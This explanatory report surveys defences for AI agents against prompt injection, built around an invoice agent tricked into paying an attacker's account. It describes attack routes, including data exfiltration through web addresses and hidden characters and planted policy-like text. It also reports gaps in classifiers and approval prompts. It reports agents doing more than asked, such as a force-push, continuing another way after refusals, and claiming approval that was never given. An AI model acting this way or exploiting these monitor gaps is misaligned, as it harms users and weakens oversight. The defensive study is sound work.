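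The researchers used reinforcement learning to retrain a copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that were not used in training. One attack used fixed text that imitates chat markers, and the other two revised their wording over about 250 attempts per task. At worst, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection followed the attacker's instructions on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), and the other copy did so on 11 (27.5%). The researchers had chosen these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the original Qwen3-4B, so the rates do not estimate how often attacks succeed in general.

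They repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with imitation training, in which the model copies the actions it took when no injection was present. The table gives the worst result in each case and the results for a third collection made with their attack tool, PIPETTE-Red.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
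| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four cases, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks. For Llama, the two collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks). The evidence that a much larger collection can produce a weaker defence therefore comes mainly from one comparison.

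He and colleagues think many of the attacks were rewordings of a few. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more rewards by repeating the trick on other tasks. Both tools also reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper had reported that its tool could earn these rewards by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist one trick and remain open to others.

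To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They reduced these descriptions to a "dictionary" of basic strategies. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explained attacks from outside the collection. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in its run.

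PIPETTE-Red uses the same score to reward new strategies. A successful attack earns an extra reward of 1 minus its score, so an attack the dictionary already explains earns almost no extra reward. The researchers rebuild the dictionary every 25 training steps, which stops the tool from repeating its latest discovery. Its score for Qwen3-4B reached about 0.60, and its attacks produced the strongest defence in all four cases. It also collected the most attacks for each model (8,299 for Qwen3-4B), so variety may not explain all of the improvement. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement.

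The other half of the remedy is meant to stop the agent from giving up whenever a document looks suspicious. PIPETTE trains the agent to check in its reasoning, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether every planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. PIPETTE also scores each token by comparing the probability the model assigns it when told to ignore the injection with the probability when told to obey it.

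After training with both halves, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, up from 61.86% before training. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that revised their wording succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 hard tasks across the three other models tested. AgentDojo shares some tools and attacker goals with the training tasks, so these results may overstate the benefit of training.

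Attack success rates alone can mislead, as a comparison with the detector PromptGuard shows. Under the attack that imitates chat markers, 0.24% of attempts succeeded against Qwen3-4B with PromptGuard, and 1.43% succeeded against the PIPETTE version. But PromptGuard discards any tool result it flags, including information the agent needs. With PromptGuard, the agent finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time, compared with 58.10% for PIPETTE and 31.90% with no defence.

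Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises buyers to ask vendors how many distinct techniques their testing covered and how often the hardened agent still finishes its job. The number of successful test attacks alone is weak evidence of how well a vendor's defence works.

### Lower probabilities without a boundary

The main objection to all these methods is that training can make a hijacked answer less likely, as SecAlign's loss does, but never impossible. An attacker can therefore keep searching for wording that still works. A policy on the payment tool, by contrast, can rule out payments to an unregistered account.

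Attackers have had some success against models trained to ignore instructions in data. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), three of whose authors also worked on SecAlign, reports that a trained attacker reliably got past both SecAlign and the instruction hierarchy. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker against their improved GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing. Peng and colleagues expect that future attacks may break SecOPD too.

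Training also relies on the surrounding software to label text correctly, so it offers little protection against attacks such as Reprompt, which arrive as the user's own message.

OpenAI concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but argues that finding and fixing attacks quickly can still "materially reduce real-world risk" by making them harder and more expensive. The human tests of GPT-5-Mini give this some support. About 1.5% of individual attempts worked before the training and 0.4% after it, even though people tried harder against the improved model. There is less public evidence for Atlas itself. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the December update had measurably reduced successful injections.

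A low success rate per attempt may not protect the invoice agent, because an attacker who can use the same model could practise in private and send the company only the email that worked. Peng and colleagues recommend limiting the model's tools and actions even after the model is trained. In the GPT-5-Mini tests, having a second copy of the model check each response reduced the human attackers' success from 11.7% of tasks to 7.1%.

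## Ask a person before consequential actions

Even a well-trained model will sometimes follow an injected instruction and propose a payment to the attacker. The company still loses nothing if a bookkeeper has to approve each payment and rejects that one.

The user knows what they meant, which detectors and trained models have to infer from text. The user may also know that this supplier would have phoned about a new bank account. They or their employer will bear the loss, so they have a reason to look closely. They can also refuse an action that no rule covers. If the invoice agent proposed emailing every supplier to ask them to resend their bank details, a policy that covers only payments would allow the emails, but a bookkeeper would probably ask why they were needed.

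Requiring human approval also leaves the agent's tools and flexibility intact. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that every agent, whichever design pattern it follows, ask for confirmation of sensitive actions where possible. Other defences, including CaMeL and Meta's Rule of Two, fall back on human approval in some cases.

### Where the request appears

In a pipeline, approval is a queue in front of a fixed step. OpenAI's tool for building workflows has a "human approval" node for this purpose. In the invoice pipeline, prepared payments would wait in the queue until the bookkeeper released them. Every item would have the same three fields, and the bookkeeper could review a day's payments in one sitting. A delay of a few hours seldom matters for a bill that is due in a month.

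In an agent, the request for approval comes just before a tool call. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to the company's *Choose a permission mode*. It then waits for an answer, so a user who goes to lunch may come back to find that it stopped after two minutes. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that these stops defeat the point of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

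Deciding which actions need approval is hard. OpenAI's guide advises developers who connect tools through the Model Context Protocol to have users confirm every operation, including reads. Including reads makes sense because a file search can bring hostile text or private data into the context. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider approval of every step impractical for an agent that queries databases, because each question and each new attempt at an answer adds more requests.

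Letting an agent take actions that look safe without approval is also risky. An email assistant might require approval only for messages to outsiders, which would let the user stop leaks to them. But an attacker could still have the assistant write to a colleague in the user's name, asking them to ignore a security alert.

### What a careful reader can miss

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that organises files by running commands on the user's computer. If it asks before each command, most users will not understand what they are approving, and an attacker can choose commands that look innocuous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a short command that looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the script contains. Uninformative approval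 requests like this contributed to the problems in 31 of the reports.

Their email assistant is a harder case, because the user can read everything on the screen and still miss the attack. The user asks for a reply to an outside message that contains an injection. The assistant drafts a sensible reply, but also encodes private information in it using characters that the screen does not display, so even a vigilant user would approve it. Ordinary code could strip out such characters before anyone sees the draft, which would be more dependable than relying on the user's review. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also point out that reviewing a message is much harder through a voice interface than on a desktop screen.

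A request for approval can look harmless even though something went wrong several steps earlier. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Injected text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look right.

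A request to approve the attacker's invoice would look just as ordinary, and few bookkeepers know their suppliers' account numbers by heart.

### Approval fatigue

People who face many requests tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The figure was 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published that March. Neither figure proves carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe and a perfect reviewer would approve most of them too.

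Users respond quite differently when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. A plan usually comes before the work starts and covers many actions, so it may be easier to judge than a single command. But the 39% does not measure how often users catch dangerous plans, because they may reject a safe plan to get a better one.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to approve certain shell commands in advance. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules such as "any Python program", which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports.

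Independent surveys find the same habits. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% had grown less careful over time. About 77% looked more closely at actions that write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected ones. Focusing on those requests is sensible, but it makes an attack easier to miss when the request looks routine.

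Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many actions they approve. The survey relied on developers' own accounts of their habits, so it does not show how many dangerous actions they approved.

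### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic tried to measure that directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions.

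Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
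| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught 6, so the commands the classifier missed were probably also harder for people to recognise as dangerous. Willison noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

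People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who clicked through fastest may also have been the most likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

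The study is good evidence that people miss a dangerous command among dozens of routine ones, but weaker evidence about how they behave when something is at stake. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a person may reasonably worry less about deleting files in a test environment than about deleting data from the company's database. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

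Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The classifier is designed to block destructive and irreversible commands, so a test with clearly dangerous commands suits it. An injected action that looks like routine work might be harder for both the classifier and human reviewers to catch.

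Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. It had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users often choose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

For the invoice agent, the study's most important limitation is that it did not test rare decisions that come with a clear explanation. A bookkeeper who gets three questions a month, each about a changed bank account, is in a very different position from a tester reviewing a fiftieth shell command. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

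### Does a better question help?

Two independent experiments suggest that it does, though neither tested professional reviewers at work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language, and seven went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

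That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, and more than a third of these were out of scope. No attacker was involved, and some of the extra actions were arguably helpful. For example, 88% of the people asked to approve each action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

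Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked about an out-of-scope action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the group that reviewed every action individually. Overall, the group with rules blocked only about 40% of out-of-scope actions, yet felt no less in control. Yan cannot say why they approved more, partly because their own rules determined which questions they saw. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, so a developer can't assume it is a cautious middle setting.

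Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four designs of the approval request. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions.

| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
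| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the `report.csv` example, the last design showed the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice records and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. It also showed the user's original instruction word for word, so the reviewer could compare the two, but it did not show whether sending the attachment would break the rule.

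Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, the log and the stated consequence did equally badly, with 7 harmful approvals out of 30 each. Real reviewers would also see far fewer harmful requests than these volunteers did, and might stop reading even well-written requests.

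The way a warning appears also affects whether people notice a problem. In an experiment with 303 people, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that 8.6% noticed something wrong with a compromised agent when a standing notice warned them, compared with 25% when an alert interrupted their work.

### A question for the invoice reviewer

The simplest request for the invoice agent would be "Pay Harlow Supplies £4,180 to account 55019926?" The bookkeeper can answer it properly only by looking up the account, and after a few hundred correct payments will probably stop doing so. Ordinary code can make the comparison every time and ask only when the numbers differ:

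> **This account differs from the one on file for Harlow Supplies.**
>
> On file since March 2023: account ending 0417.
> On this invoice: account ending 9926, from an email received today.
>
> You may not be able to recover a payment once it is sent. Call the supplier on the number in the register before you change the account.
>
> Pay the account on file / Hold this invoice / Start a change of account

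If the company pays 400 invoices a month and three suppliers' accounts differ, the bookkeeper answers three questions instead of 400. Those questions are much more likely to be worth investigating, so the bookkeeper is less likely to get used to clicking "yes". Asking can also catch ordinary invoice fraud.

The software should take every line of the request from the register and the actual tool call, because an agent that has followed an injection may describe its action misleadingly. Hossain and colleagues also recommend checking again if the details change after the person has approved them. Otherwise, the company could pay a different account number from the one the bookkeeper approved.

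Salerno and colleagues suggest two further safeguards. Software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Even after ten approved payments to Harlow Supplies, the agent should still ask when the supplier's account changes. People should also be able to refuse a whole approach as well as a single action. One of their interviewees had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. If the bookkeeper puts the invoice on hold, the agent should not be able to register "Harlow Supplies Ltd" as a new supplier and pay that instead.

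The phone call is the part of this check that neither the code nor a model reading the same email can replace. The call has to go to the number in the register, because an attacker who can put a false account on an invoice can also put a false phone number on it.

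## Check each action before it runs

An action check is software that tests each tool call the model proposes and lets the tool run only if the call passes. Software can apply the same check to every call, whereas a person approving hundreds of them will eventually stop looking closely.

The main argument for checking each action before it runs is that an agent has to act before it can do harm. Even if it reads the attacker's passage and plans to follow it, the company loses nothing until it sends a payment or an email. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), which proposes one such check, counts an attack as successful only if an unauthorised action takes effect.

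Actions are also fewer and more uniform than text. An attacker can word an instruction in endless ways, but the payment tool accepts only a payee, an amount and an account number. Any effect the email has on the payment must appear in those fields, where code can inspect it.

The check also doesn't have to establish why the model proposed the action. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes some planted text that got past a detector. Under the "post-onboarding protocol" in that text, after a new colleague joins Slack, someone must collect the messages from every channel and send them to an outside website for an audit. The wording resembles ordinary company policy, but sending every message to an unknown website is much easier to recognise as dangerous.

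The check also helps when there is no attacker. Anthropic lists four reasons a coding agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, it follows an injection, or it pursues a goal of its own. Blocking the action prevents the harm in all four cases.

The argument is weaker for systems that only write text. If an injection leads a model to give a poor CV a high score, or to leave a warning out of a summary, there may be no tool call to inspect. He and colleagues say their system is not meant to stop such attacks.

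### Fixed rules

The most dependable action checks are rules in ordinary code. The table applies five common kinds of rule to the invoice system, where the attacker's passage is an instruction to pay a genuine debt into the wrong account.

| Rule | Example | Effect on the malicious invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed tools | The agent can create payments but cannot edit the supplier register | None, because paying invoices is its job |
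| Argument types | The account number must have the right number of digits | None, because the attacker's account is real |
| Spending limits | No payment above £10,000 without approval | None, because the amount is normal |
| Permitted recipients | Emails may go only to addresses in the supplier register | None on the payment, but it stops an email to the attacker |
| Comparison with trusted records | The account must match the supplier register | Holds the payment |

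The rules that fail to block this invoice still limit what else the attacker can do. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer's software caps the refunds they can give each customer, even when the worker believes a lie. A spending limit on the invoice agent would likewise cap the size of a fraudulent payment.

Only the comparison with the register stops this fraud. A programmer adds it to the pipeline between extracting the details and preparing the payment. If the model has returned the attacker's account, it won't match the one on file, and the code holds the payment for the bookkeeper.

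In the agent, the same comparison belongs inside the payment tool, so that it runs on every payment request, whatever the agent read earlier. If it were a separate tool, an agent that had followed an injection could skip it. The comparison code never processes the email, so no wording in the email can change the result. It doesn't need CaMeL's labels either, because a wrong number fails the comparison wherever it came from.

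The company could go further and remove the account number from the tool's arguments. The agent would then name only the supplier and the amount, and the tool would take the account from the register, so an attacker couldn't substitute a different one. But the software would no longer detect when the invoice and the register disagree, so the company could miss a warning of attempted fraud or a supplier's real change of bank.

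Either version depends on the register being accurate. If the agent could edit the register, the attacker could use the passage to instruct it to add the new account first and then make the payment. The check also has to cover every way of moving money, a principle security engineers call complete mediation. If the agent could open the bank's website in a browser, a rule inside the payment tool would not cover payments made there.

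### Safe Url

Although a company can list its suppliers, nobody can list every web page that a general-purpose assistant might need, so OpenAI built a different kind of rule, called Safe Url. Most of the attacks that OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to make it send secret information from a conversation to a third party. OpenAI says that safety training stops most of the attacks it knows about. Safe Url is for the attacks that training doesn't stop.

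An attacker can steal data by having the assistant put it into a web address, as in EchoLeak. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites is not enough to prevent this. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, much as the permitted Teams service did in EchoLeak. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms, which users would learn to click through.

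Safe Url checks the exact address instead of the site. OpenAI keeps an index of public addresses, compiled by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address newly made up to carry a particular user's data is very unlikely to be in it. If the address the agent is trying to open is in the index, it opens automatically. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another way or shows the user what information the request would send and asks for confirmation.

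This check does not require anyone to decide whether a page is hostile. But it may leave a gap, because an attacker can get addresses into a public index in advance. In principle, they could publish a page for each letter of the alphabet and have the agent open them in an order that spells out a password. OpenAI says only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain private data, and that the check does not make a page's content trustworthy.

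Safe Url covers page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in ChatGPT's research tool. Coverage matters because in two of the ReLeak attacks on Copilot, other Microsoft services fetched the address, so a check only on pages that Copilot itself opened would have missed both attacks.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Fixed rules work best when each tool does one thing. Claude Code can run any shell command through a single tool, and nobody can write a rule for everything that tool might do. Claude Code's auto mode therefore uses a model to judge many of the actions. Since version 2.1.283, new terminal sessions have started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

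The design, which Anthropic described in March 2026, has one layer for what the agent reads and another for what it does. In the first layer, a probe scans each file, web page or other tool result. If the content looks like an injection, the agent still receives it, but the probe adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request.

The second layer sorts actions into three tiers:

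1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions that the user has allowed in advance, although auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the developer can review them later with version control.
3. A classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and file changes elsewhere on the computer.

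The classifier is a language model whose prompt contains more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion, disabling logs and sending internal data outside. The prompt also defines which places count as "inside", by default only the code repository the user is working in. The classifier has to judge the real effect of an action, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier considers what the script does.

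The check works in two stages. In the first, a model answers only yes or no and is told to block the action when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model receives the same information again and is told to reason carefully before deciding. This saves computing time because the model reasons only about flagged actions.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

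### What the classifier does not receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the tool results, where an attacker's text would normally be. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a website "for validation", and the agent tries to. The classifier can flag this without seeing the file, because the user never asked to send passwords anywhere.

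Anthropic also removes everything the agent writes about its own actions. An agent that has followed an injection might write that the user had already approved the action, and the classifier might allow it on that basis.

The classifier loses some useful information this way. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found it in a search result or made it up. Anthropic accepts this loss, partly because including the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

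Delegation needs an extra check because one agent's instruction to another appears to the second agent as a user's message. A classifier watching only the second agent would therefore treat the work as authorised. Multi-CaMeL addresses this by keeping untrusted values out of the instruction. Auto mode instead checks the instruction before the first agent sends it. It also reviews the second agent's actions at the end, in case an injection took effect during the work, but at that point it can only add a warning.

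### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted, and artificial attempts to send data out.

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real overeager actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
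| Dangerous actions missed (1,000 artificial attempts to send data out) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage considers only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It also adds misses when it releases overeager actions. On these figures, it released about 95% of the harmless actions the first stage had flagged and about 11% of the overeager ones. This cut false alarms from 850 to roughly 40 in 10,000 calls. With 850, the agent would have kept running into blocks, and users might have turned the check off.

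The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only about nine of 52 actions, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. None of these tests measured injections directly, but a later one by the company Trajectory Labs did.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. One user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's history. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

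An attacker could exploit the same weakness by planting a request that resembles something the user asked for. Anthropic has since made sending code or secrets to an outside party a "hard deny", which the classifier should never approve, whether or not the user consented. A user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

The classifier also improved after two weeks of testing by the AI safety company Apollo Research, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The updated classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss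 rate fell from 12% to 7%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 17% figure, which came from a different set of actions.

Another problem is that some actions skip the classifier. OwnYourAI's *Measuring the Permission Gate* reports an independent test in which auto mode missed 81.0% of unsafe actions. The test was made hard by using deliberately ambiguous requests, so 81.0% is not a reliable estimate for ordinary use. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier never judged. An agent can sometimes use a file edit to do what the classifier would have blocked as a command. In October 2026, *Shall We Approve?* found that file operations in the working folder could still skip the classifier.

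### Does the action follow from the user's request?

Four research systems from 2026 offer other ways to check actions without writing a rule for every tool. They differ mainly in what they compare each action with.

One approach is to compare each proposed action with a plan made before any untrusted text arrives. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) gives a separate planner only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and the planner lists the actions likely to be needed. If the agent's proposed action exactly matches one on the list, the action runs. If it uses a tool that is not on the list, the system blocks it. If the tool is listed but the details differ, another model checks whether the difference is harmless, such as "lastweek" instead of "last_week". Unlike CaMeL, PlanGuard lets the agent read everything and choose its own next step, but the agent still cannot use a tool that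 the planner failed to list.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on 1,054 attacks, using an agent explicitly told to obey any command in a tool result. The attack success rate fell from 72.8% to zero, and PlanGuard wrongly blocked 1.49% of harmless cases. Without the model that judges differences, it would have blocked 27% to 38% of them. The benchmark has 62 attacker tools and only 17 user tools, so many of the attacks probably called a tool that was not on the list. PlanGuard blocks those calls automatically, which makes the zero less impressive. PlanGuard also needs up to two additional kinds of model call, but Gong and Deng did not measure the overhead.

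AttriGuard instead tests whether the agent would have proposed the action if the outside text had contained no commands. At each step, a model rewrites the tool results to keep the facts but weaken the instructions. For example, a direct order to send a report becomes a neutral statement that the text contains this request. The system then reruns the agent's latest step with the rewritten text, keeping its earlier actions the same. If the agent proposes the same call, or one that a model judges equivalent, the original call goes ahead. If the agent no longer proposes the call, the outside text was probably controlling it.

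No fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard on AgentDojo with any of the four models that He and colleagues tried. When an attacking program had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases, it succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3 70B. Every successful attack got the agent to visit a particular website. A hint that the site had more information was enough, because visiting it could plausibly help with the task. AttriGuard roughly tripled the time per task, from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 with Llama. With Llama, it also doubled the number of tokens.

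*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* argues that knowing what prompted an action is not enough. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the agent has to get the file's name from a search result, so the result properly influences the action. But if the result also contains a request to send a copy to another address, the agent has no authority to send that copy. SARA, the system proposed in the paper, keeps separate records of requests found in outside text and of what the user has authorised.

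SARA begins by turning the user's request into a list of permitted effects. A model then reads each tool result in isolation and notes any action it calls for, along with details such as the recipient. Once it finds such a request, every later action with outside effects has to pass three tests:

- The action must be within what the user asked for.
- Anything it depends on must come from earlier steps that SARA allowed and that succeeded.
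- Each detail must have its own support, from the user's request, from those earlier steps or from a safe default.

A detail that first appeared in an outside request is no better supported when it appears again later, so an attacker cannot make an address look legitimate by having the agent save it to a file and read it back.

Without a defence, attacks succeeded 15.8% to 33.3% of the time on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent discovers along the way. With SARA, they succeeded at most 0.63% of the time. SARA lowered the share of harmless tasks the agents completed by 6 to 12 percentage points, compared with 16 to 40 points for CaMeL. It used 1.91 times as many input tokens on AgentDojo and 2.21 times as many on AgentDyn. One weakness is that SARA skips the three tests if the model that first reads the tool results finds no request for action.

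The last of the four systems, *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), looks for injections in the outside text that influenced an action. The agent first predicts one to three tools that it might need next. If it then chooses a different tool, ActGuard hides pieces of the outside text one at a time and measures how much each affects the choice. If it chooses a predicted tool, ActGuard searches the text for the source of the action's details, such as an address. Another model judges whether the passages ActGuard finds are injections. ActGuard hides the confirmed injections, and the agent tries the step again. The agent keeps the rest of the document and can finish the user's task.

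Checking only which tool an agent uses is not enough, because the details of the action matter too. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, ActGuard reduced attack success from 51.1% to 2.1%, while the average time per task rose from 53.5 to 105.7 seconds. Its search for the source of an action's details mattered most. In one part of the benchmark, removing that search raised attack success from 3.0% to 24.5%. Removing SARA's test of individual details also increased attack success, to about 2.5%.

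| System | What it tests | Attack success, before and after | Effect on harmless work | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard | Does the action fit a plan made without untrusted data? | 72.8% → 0% | 1.49% of cases wrongly blocked | Up to two kinds of model call, cost not measured |
| AttriGuard (Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDojo) | Would the agent propose it without the outside commands? | 33.0% → 0% on the strongest fixed attack | Tasks completed: 57.6% → 67.4% | About 3 times the time |
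| SARA (GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn) | Did the user authorise it, whatever prompted it? | 16.1% → 0.17% | Tasks completed: 65.0% → 56.0% | 2.21 times the input tokens |
| ActGuard (GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn) | Does the text behind it pass an audit? | 51.1% → 2.1% | Tasks completed: 46.7% → 48.3% | About twice the time |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems because the tests differed too much. SARA and ActGuard were both tested with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, but without a defence, 16.1% of attacks succeeded in SARA's tests and 51.1% in ActGuard's. The SARA tests used more tasks and averaged over four styles of attack. Comparisons within one test are more useful. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* retested AttriGuard and found that between 0.48% and 1.17% of attacks succeeded, so AttriGuard's perfect score did not fully carry over. SARA did slightly better in the same tests, but its own developers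 ran them.

All four systems have trouble with the malicious invoice, because a user who asks an agent to pay a bill usually expects it to take the account number from the bill. Gong and Deng acknowledge that for a request such as "Pay the bill in the email", PlanGuard can confirm that paying is expected but not which account is right. ActGuard's instructions to its auditing model give a bill's account number as an example of harmless text. AttriGuard's rewriting would remove the attacker's command but keep the claim that the supplier has a new account, so the agent might well choose that account again.

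SARA might block the payment, since the account number came from an outside request. But legitimate invoices also specify which account to pay. Read strictly, SARA's rule could block those payments too, even if the agent later found the same number in the supplier register.

### When a second check helps

Developers often combine checks in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks, and either can stop an attack alone. If their failures are independent, only 10% × 10% = 1% of attacks get past both. In general, the share that gets past both is:

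P(first check misses) × P(second check misses, given that the first missed)

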